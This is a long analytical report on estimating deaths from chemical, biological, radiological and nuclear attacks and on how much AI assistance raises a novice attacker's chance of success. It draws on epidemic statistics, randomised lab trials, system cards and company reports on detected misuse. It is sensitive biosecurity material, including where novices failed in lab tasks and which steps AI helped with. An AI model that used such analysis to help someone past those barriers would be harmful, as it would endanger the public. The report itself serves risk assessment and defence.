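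Zero events in 80 years does not mean that the risk is zero. If the chance of an attack is the same every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 80 quiet years is:

**(1 − yearly probability)^80**

A low yearly probability makes 80 quiet years likely, and a high one makes them very unlikely. Statisticians often reject any rate that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that survives this test:

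**3 ÷ 80 years = 3.75% a year**

The record suggests that the baseline risk has been below about 3.7% a year, but does not show how far below. Righetti's central estimates of 0.15% a year without advanced AI help and 1.05% with it are both compatible with the record.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (Righetti, without AI help) | 89% | 99% |
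| 1.05% (Righetti, with AI help) | 43% | 90% |
| 3.75% (limit from the rule of three) | 5% | 68% |
| 12.75% (top of Righetti's 90% interval with AI help) | Under 0.01% | 26% |

The quiet record is about twice as likely at a rate of 0.15% as at 1.05%, which is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The record cannot test the AI-assisted figures or rule out 12.75%, which describes a possible future, because almost all of those 80 years passed before anyone had an AI system that could help.

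Some analysts would prefer a single estimate to an upper limit. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without to the record, which gives 1 ÷ 82, or 1.2% a year. A common alternative adds half of each, which gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or 0.6%. Both estimates are several times higher than Righetti's baseline. The first is twice the second because, with no attacks in the record, the result depends heavily on the formula.

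The assumption that every year was alike is also doubtful. Biological techniques have become much easier since 1945, so the early decades are weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do today. If only the last 20 years are relevant, the limit rises to 3 ÷ 20, or 15% a year. Motivation may also come in waves, with several people trying in the same few years. A long quiet period may then mean only that no wave has yet involved this kind of weapon.

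The record is more useful for ruling out extreme claims. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior figures in the United States predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. If a given type of attack had a 50% chance of happening in any ten-year period, the chance of going 25 years without one would be only 18%.

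It will take a long time to learn from future experience whether AI has raised the risk of an epidemic attack. If AI raised that risk to 1.05% a year tomorrow, ten years without such an attack would still be 90% likely, and ruling out that rate by the 5% test would take about 284 years without one.

Righetti therefore estimates the steps before an epidemic separately, because some of them have happened often enough to leave evidence. The database lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half appear to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. From a separate set of case studies, Righetti judges that about two such people in 30 years might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have obtained one. This gives a starting figure for motivation, but it rests on very few cases and a good deal of guesswork about what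 people would have done with better options.

### What AI companies have detected

AI companies can observe people asking for help before any attack takes place, which gives them evidence that incident databases lack. They have published little of it so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. That includes Anthropic, which had published three threat reports in 2025.

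The new report describes five biological cases. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They used its Claude models for tasks such as drafting grant applications, planning experiments and analysing data, on subjects that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one case, Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. Anthropic banned the accounts but says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

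Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, reads the cases differently. He reviewed the report before its release and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Both views could be right, since a scientist with no wish to hurt anyone may still be working for a state weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most researchers believed their work was basic or defensive.

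On either reading, the cases provide almost no evidence about novices. An analyst also can't treat them as a count of attempts, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable activity it had found, not as a representative sample. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying by 12 to get 420 a year would count long projects again every month, and wouldn't show how many of them aimed at a weapon.

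Accounts also do not match people one to one. One account in the report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a single person can open several accounts. Intent is even harder to establish. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make their requests look like normal research. A count based on stated intent would therefore miss many of the most dangerous users and include people who were joking, writing fiction or testing the model.

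Even an accurate automated filter would mostly flag harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users would flag about 10,009 people. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those people would be attackers.

Company records also miss anyone who uses another developer's model or runs one privately. Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that chatbots are not the most important AI tools for biological design, so even complete chatbot records would leave out some of the relevant work.

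In November 2025 an anti-terrorism squad in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered an alleged plot to carry out mass poisonings with ricin, led by a doctor who had consulted search engines and at least one chatbot. Alexe reports that the doctor had not produced a usable weapon when the authorities stopped him. The case is another known attempt involving AI, but the attacker was again not a novice, and Alexe's account does not show whether the chatbot told him anything that the search engines had not.

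## How many people would be harmed if an attack succeeded?

Harm per success, the last term of the basic equation, needs a different model for each kind of weapon. Unlike a poison, an infection can spread from the people it first reaches to others.

| Weapon | What the toll mainly depends on | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical agents, toxins, non-contagious microbes | Number exposed, dose, treatment | Number of people within reach |
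| Contagious disease | How easily it spreads, share of the infected who die | Immunity, control measures |
| Radiological | Dose, area contaminated | Amount of radioactive material |
| Nuclear | Energy released, number of people nearby | Availability of weapons material |

### Poisons and microbes that do not spread

For chemical agents, toxins and microbes that do not pass from person to person, the calculation is:

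**deaths = people exposed × chance of death at the dose received × (1 − share whom treatment saves)**

The chance of death follows a dose-response curve. It stays near zero at low doses, rises steeply over a middle range and levels off near certainty. People in the same attack receive very different doses, so an analyst has to group them by dose.

| Dose | People | Chance of death without treatment | Deaths |
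|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Medium | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Low | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.04% | 104 |

If treatment saves 60% of those who would otherwise die, the number of deaths falls to about 42. One per cent of the people exposed account for nearly half the deaths. An analyst who assumed all 10,000 received the high dose would predict 5,000 deaths without treatment, almost fifty times too many.

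Of the attacks described earlier, the Oregon attack killed none of its victims, the Tokyo subway attack killed about 0.2% and the anthrax letters killed 23%.

An error in one of this model's inputs changes the estimated toll roughly in proportion, so doubling the number exposed doubles the toll. Treatment is a partial exception, because it saves a smaller share of the victims if doctors recognise the cause late or casualties outnumber hospital beds. The toll then grows faster than the number exposed.

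### Contagious disease and the reproduction number

If an attack spreads a contagious disease, the people first exposed may be a tiny fraction of those eventually harmed. The total depends largely on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects.

If R is 0.5, one case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which comes to 2. For any R below 1, the sum is:

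**average total cases = 1 ÷ (1 − R)**

At R = 0.9 the average is 10 cases, and at R = 0.99 it is 100. The outbreak always dies out eventually.

When R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each generation of cases is on average larger than the last. Growth continues until too few people remain susceptible or control measures bring R below 1. An outbreak with R above 1 can still end early by chance if the first few patients infect nobody. *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (Antal and Krapivsky, 2012) gives the probability of this as 1/R in a simple model that starts with one case.

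| R | Average cases if R is below 1 | Chance that the outbreak dies out early | Share of population infected if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | – |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | – |
| 1.1 | – | 91% | 18% |
| 1.5 | – | 67% | 58% |
| 2 | – | 50% | 80% |

The last column comes from a standard epidemic equation, which assumes that nobody is immune at the start, everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour.

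Small errors in R matter most when R is near 1. For example, if a disease kills 1% of those infected and R = 0.9, one initial case in a city of 10 million people leads to an average of 10 infections and 0.1 deaths. If R = 1.1, that case has a 9% chance of starting an epidemic that infects about 1.76 million people and kills 17,600, so the average rises to about 160,000 infections and 1,600 deaths. An increase in R of less than a quarter therefore multiplies expected deaths by about 16,000.

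The same error in R matters little when R is well below 1. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) estimated that R for monkeypox was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42), using cases recorded in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984. Across that interval, the average number of cases per introduction ranges only from about 1.3 to 1.7.

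R is an average, and some patients infect many more people than others do. When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith allowed for this, their model predicted more isolated cases, more large clusters and fewer medium-sized ones. A large early cluster is therefore weak evidence that a disease spreads unusually well.

R also depends on how people respond. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (Rapallo, Scalas and Terna, 2025) simulated COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, with 4,350 simulated people representing its population. In 5,000 runs without restrictions, each starting with two infected people, about 90% became large epidemics, which typically infected 56% of the population. Another 5,000 runs added closures and a lockdown modelled on those of 2020. More outbreaks died out early, most runs infected less than 29% of the population, and the worst infected about 41%.

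An uncontrolled epidemic continues after enough people are immune to bring R down to 1, because many people are still infectious at that point. *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* proves that, in the standard model, these later infections can amount to at most almost 30% of the population, which happens when R starts at about 2.15. In that case, the number of infected people begins to fall once 54% of the population has caught the disease, but 83% catch it in the end.

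### What natural epidemics show about severity

No model of this kind can give a death toll for an unspecified future attack, because the analyst doesn't know R, the fatality rate or how the public would respond. Researchers therefore use the death tolls of natural epidemics.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, including 182 with both a death toll and a duration. For each of these 182, it calculates intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. It then fits a curve showing how often epidemics exceed each level of intensity.

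For the most severe epidemics, the probability of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71. An epidemic at least ten times as intense is therefore about a fifth as likely, so each tenfold range of intensity adds about twice as much to the average as the range below it. Rare, very large epidemics therefore account for much of the average, a pattern known as a heavy tail.

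*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018), for example, lists seven influenza pandemics since 1700 with usable death estimates. Six killed between 400,000 and 2 million people each. The seventh, in 1918–20, killed 20 to 50 million, or about three-quarters to nine-tenths of all the deaths on the list. An analyst with data on only the other six would estimate an average of about a million deaths per pandemic.

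The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for events larger than any on record. Fan and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed curve and a thinner-tailed exponential curve so that severe pandemics contributed equally to the average under both. For a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918, the curves gave similar waiting times of 175 and 150 years. For one that killed perhaps 100 million people, the heavy-tailed curve gave 875 years and the exponential curve gave 27 million years. A commercial risk-modelling firm had estimated 1,000 years, much closer to the heavy-tailed result.

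Researchers still disagree about how heavy the tail is. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They found that a curve fitted directly to these tolls has an infinite average, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. After correcting for that limit, they estimated an average of about 7 million.

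Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and concluded that other curves fit equally well. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) offers a truncated lognormal curve as an alternative, which also has a heavy tail in the broad sense used here but has a finite average without any correction. The disagreement is therefore mainly about epidemics beyond the range of the data, and 72 data points cannot settle it.

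One theoretical reason to expect very unequal tolls is that modest differences in an epidemic's growth rate produce huge differences in how many people it harms (Taleb, 2020, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*). One case becomes about a million after 100 days if cases double every five days, but about 34 million if they double every four. In practice, immunity and control measures would slow both epidemics, though perhaps only after many deaths.

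Economists who estimate the average intensity of pandemics have to decide where to cut off the tail of the distribution. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) adapts the curve from Marani and colleagues and caps intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. In today's population that is about 140 million deaths a year. With their published parameters, doubling the cap raises the average intensity by about 25%. Removing the cap, so that the curve runs to human extinction, makes the average about 3.5 times as high.

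| Source | Evidence | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemics since 1600 | 2.2 million deaths per year of epidemic |
| Glennerster and colleagues | The same curve with a capped tail | 1.5 million deaths per year of epidemic |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza pandemics | About 20 million deaths per pandemic |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics since 429 BC | About 7 million deaths per epidemic |

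The first two averages, as Righetti reports them, are yearly rates. Righetti converts them to totals by assuming that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives 4.4 million and 3 million deaths. The conversion is rough. Marani and colleagues put recorded COVID-19 deaths at 2.5 million a year, or 7.5 million over three years, while Righetti puts excess deaths from the pandemic at 20 million over three years. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, so they include victims who were never tested.

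The frequency of natural epidemics is separate from their severity, and estimates of it have changed. The original article by Marani and colleagues gave an average wait of 59 years for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19. The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Glennerster and colleagues, who use the corrected work, put the wait at about 105 years. An estimate of harm from deliberate attacks uses the number of attempts and their success rate instead of the frequency of natural epidemics.

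### Are natural epidemics a fair guide to deliberate ones?

Righetti uses natural epidemics as a proxy for a deliberate one. In the comparison of sources mentioned earlier, excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range of average death tolls from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million, so the highest average falls by at least three-quarters. The comparison omits Fan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million, which would raise the top of the range more than fourfold.

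One argument for the proxy is that very different diseases, including plague, influenza and cholera, appear to follow a single curve. If the details of a disease make little difference to the overall pattern, its origin may not either. Righetti also considers how the pathogens attackers choose might differ from natural ones. Attackers might settle for a virus that is easier to make than the deadliest ones, which would lower the average. But they would also be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

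The historical data probably overstate the danger in one respect. Marani and colleagues wanted to study diseases that spread without much medical interference, so they excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and all epidemics after 1945. In a modern epidemic, doctors would have antibiotics, vaccines and intensive care. Public restrictions can also reduce deaths, and Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without them.

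People now travel further and faster than they did in 1700, and a designed pathogen might be worse than anything in the historical record. Historical data contain no information about that possibility. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2017) left bioterrorism out of their review of pandemic risks because there was too little historical data and too much uncertainty.

Righetti also compared the historical curve from Marani and colleagues with a survey of forecasters and subject-matter experts. The respondents thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the curve implies. Righetti suggests that a virus that deadly may be much harder to design deliberately. The survey is only a partial check, because the respondents had seen the historical estimates before answering.

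The proxy is better for showing how widely death tolls could vary than for estimating the average, which depends on epidemics so large that there are almost no historical examples. In raw numbers, the 1918 influenza is the only epidemic since 1600 that may have killed 100 million people, and only the highest estimates put its toll that high. An analyst who thinks a lone attacker could not cause such an epidemic should use an average closer to 1 million than to Righetti's 2.5 million.

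### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon may kill few people and still do enormous damage. The best evidence comes from an accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in September 1987, when people unknowingly broke open a radiation source from a disused clinic. The contents spread through homes before anyone recognised the danger. *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1988) describes the consequences.

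Four people died and 249 were contaminated. The authorities screened about 112,000 people to find those contaminated, or roughly 450 for each contaminated person and 28,000 for each death. Workers demolished several houses, removed topsoil and collected about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

The four deaths come to only about $57 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, so an estimate of radiological harm needs a separate figure for screening, clean-up and contaminated property.

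The number of people is itself disputed, because radiation can cause cancer decades later. Many radiation-protection bodies assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. A common approximation is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body. Suppose a million people each receive one thousandth of a sievert, less than half of what the average person receives from natural sources in a year:

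**1,000,000 people × 0.001 sieverts × 5% per sievert = 50 deaths**

Nobody could confirm those 50 deaths, because about 200,000 of the million people would die of cancer anyway, and normal variation in that number would be too large for the extra deaths to be detected. People who count these deaths argue that there is no proven safe dose, so leaving them out means assuming the risk is zero. Critics reply that the 5% figure comes largely from people who received much higher doses, and that the true effect at such low doses could be smaller or zero. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, uses the proportional assumption to set safety rules but advises against multiplying tiny doses by large populations to predict deaths.

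Estimates of deaths from radiation depend heavily on who is counted, as the 1986 Chernobyl accident shows. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A year later, Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Much of the difference comes from including hundreds of millions of people who received very low doses. Listing immediate deaths and projected cancers separately would let readers decide how much weight to give the projections.

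### Nuclear weapons

Even a small nuclear weapon would cause extreme harm, because it kills through blast, heat and radiation at once. Estimates of how many people the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The death toll of an attack today would depend on how much energy the weapon released and how many people were nearby. A crude device might release only a fraction of its intended energy.

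AI may add little risk even when a successful attack would be severe. A nuclear weapon, for example, needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and written advice cannot substitute for either. States produce these materials in large industrial facilities and guard them closely.

Suppose an explosion would kill 100,000 people, an attacker has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting the material, and the chance of completing every other step is 10%. The expected toll is one death per attempt. If AI made all the other steps certain, the expected toll would rise to its limit of 10 deaths. If the chance of getting the material were 1 in 100, the limit would be 1,000 deaths. The most important number is therefore the chance of getting the material, which a chatbot's advice does little to change. The argument is weaker for attackers who are not novices, such as a state that already has the facilities to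 produce the material.

### Why official scenarios exceed the observed tolls

Some of the most widely repeated figures for biological attacks come from official scenarios. In *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970), consultants to the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that one attack on a city of five million people could cause 250,000 casualties, including about 100,000 deaths.

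The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, published larger figures in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). In its scenarios for an attack on the Washington area, a biological weapon would kill 130,000 to 3 million people and a chemical weapon would kill 300 to 8,000. For comparison, it estimated that a hydrogen bomb would kill 570,000 to 1.9 million.

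No biological attack by a non-state group has come anywhere near these totals. Even the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of over a million people, killed at least 66 in 1979. Chemical attacks have come closer to the estimates for chemical weapons, but only when states carried them out. Iraq's attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, while Aum's worst chemical attack killed 13.

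The gap exists mainly because the scenarios describe attacks that work as planned. They assume a capable attacker with a large amount of effective material that reaches many unprotected people. The WHO figure for deaths also assumes little or no treatment. Real attackers have fallen short on several of these factors at once, and the shortfalls multiply. If five factors each reach only a fifth of their assumed value, a scenario's death toll falls from 100,000 to 32.

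The scenarios are still useful to a government planning hospital capacity because they indicate how bad a competent attack could be. However, using their totals as the harm per success overstates expected harm when much smaller attacks also count as successes. Suppose that 1% of attempts harm somebody. If every harmful attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths per attempt. But if only one harmful attack in 100 reaches that scale and the rest kill 10 people each, the average harmful attack kills about 1,010 people, and the expected toll is only about 10 deaths per attempt.

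Even in that example, the rare attack that goes as planned accounts for 99% of the expected deaths, so an analyst cannot discard the scenarios and use only the observed tolls. Past attacks provide little evidence on whether 1 in 100 is the right share. If none of 30 harmful attacks had reached that scale, the rule of three would only rule out shares above about 10%.

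## How much does AI raise a novice's chance of success?

Nobody can directly test how much AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack, because the test would mean letting people make weapons. Researchers instead set harmless tasks that need similar skills and compare how well people do with and without AI.

The early studies tested people's written plans and answers, but not whether they could do the laboratory work they described. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between teams with AI and teams without it. In the same year, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically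 significant. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest of its kind. Righetti, whose estimates appear throughout the earlier sections, is one of the paper's senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial.

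The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All participants received four hours of training in using AI. Then 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

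Participants attempted five tasks, all with harmless materials: measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting), keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a sample of RNA. The organisers told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

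The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
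| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** | **0.76** |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. None of these results is significant, though the one for cell culture comes closest.

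Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, there would be about a 12% chance of getting a P value that low in at least one of five independent tests. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens the randomized comparison, since having AI may have affected who stayed.

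### What nine successes can establish

AI lowered the core success rate by 1.4 percentage points in this sample. A rough 95% interval for the true difference uses the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one trial to the next by chance:

**standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) = 3.8 percentage points**

**interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 percentage points**

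This approximation is unreliable with so few successes. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got −9.9 to +6.9.

An exact method avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes. Nine people succeeded in all. If AI made no difference, at least four of the nine would be in the AI group 76% of the time, which gives the P value of 0.76. The same method gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.15 to 3.8 for the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates.

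The result therefore rules out a very large effect on these tasks with these models. The researchers chose the trial's size by assuming that AI would raise the core success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain far outside the interval. A 10-point gain, the size in Righetti's capability threshold, is also outside the interval, but only slightly.

AI could still double the success rate. That would raise it from 6.6% to 13.2%, a gain of 6.6 points, which is inside the published interval. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

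For estimating harm, the ratio of the success rates with and without AI usually matters more than the difference in percentage points. A real attacker's chance of success is probably far below 6.6%, so a gain of several points in the laboratory would not carry over unchanged to a real attack. A doubling of the success rate might carry over, and in the basic equation it would double expected deaths. The trial's results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate and also with AI cutting it by three-quarters.

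### Partial progress

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the many successes in pipetting and cell culture could help estimate AI's effect on the harder tasks. The model also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

In the model, AI multiplied the success rate on the three core tasks by an estimated 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that it helped at all. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI would help.

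The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, so the statistical model turned an apparent loss into an estimated gain. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well success at the easier tasks predicts success at the harder ones. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, although three other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates.

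Modest benefits on individual tasks can combine into a large benefit for a whole project. If AI multiplied the success rate of each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or about 2.9. This requires AI to help with every step, and in the trial it may not have helped with cloning.

Hong and colleagues found clearer signs that AI helped when they measured how far people got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Their model gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group.

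Faster progress matters if an attacker has more time than the participants did. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A participant who had reached a late step by then might have finished with another month or might have been stuck, and it's impossible to tell from the trial which.

### Why the models did not help more

The participants with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day, but those who used it more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube most often as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

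One possible explanation is that the hard part was manual, so text could not have helped. Another is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested the second explanation by reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks. The team came from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

For molecular cloning, participants had to plan the work on a computer before starting in the laboratory. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the hands-on work. But the notebooks showed that many people had also requested several wrong materials, and then used those.

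| Stage of the cloning task (AI group) | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, the success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice about the plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions.

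If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a good plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Only 14 of the 77 people in the AI group produced the virus, a task for which the organisers supplied the DNA, so even with better cloning advice, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks without more help with virus production.

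### How far out of date is the trial?

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available in the fifth week of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of models, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both in November 2026. That month, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

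Evidence from computer-based tasks is more recent and shows a much larger benefit from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with no particular background in biology on eight sets of problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. This result probably differs so much from the laboratory trial's because of the type of task. A novice can answer a question by passing on the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to put the answer into practice and notice when it is wrong.

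The companies publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The most detailed recent test with people is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus, and graded the protocols for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

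| Help available | Protocols | Average number of fatal errors (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. The model alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so their training seems to have added little on this task. But even the best protocol in the Mythos Preview group had two fatal errors. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.6 group made more errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four to fit in the 16 hours. A difference of one error between groups may therefore mean little.

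These results do not cover novices, and no one carried out the protocols. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect protocol would leave a considerable gap between writing and execution. The same model scored 57% on a test of virology questions, compared with an average of 22% for experts, so even a model that answers questions far better than experts can help them write a plan that would fail.

By September 2026 Anthropic had reached a firmer view about less skilled users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Like OpenAI's High threshold, this judgement concerns capability and does not give a success rate.

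OpenAI similarly rates its GPT-6.2 models High for biology, as described earlier, and its recent tests also give little information about novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a passage of the system card about a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of laboratory work by itself in a well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning. In another test, two experts used simple, open-ended questions to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. They found the model weak at inventing new threats, which is reassuring, but a novice would be more likely to attempt something already known.

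AI progress in biology may also have slowed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. However, the report compares it with other recent models, not with those of mid-2025.

Once a company concludes that a model can help novices, it has less reason to keep measuring how much. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having passed its lower threshold, so it concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. The review urges the company to run more tests with people. Without them, anyone estimating harm lacks recent data on how often novices succeed.

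The ratio of 1.42 is therefore best treated as a figure for mid-2025. The corrected mistakes suggest that a similar trial today, again without safety classifiers, would find a larger benefit. Any estimate of how much larger would be a guess, because the evidence about newer models comes from computer tests and plans by trained biologists, and neither covers the stage at which most of the trial's participants failed.

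### Is practical skill a strong barrier?

Much of the disagreement about novices concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. If an attack requires a lot of it, better advice will not help novices much.

Sceptics of AI uplift argue mainly from past weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even state programmes with money and trained scientists struggled because know-how did not pass easily from one team to another. Danzig explained Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons in a similar way.

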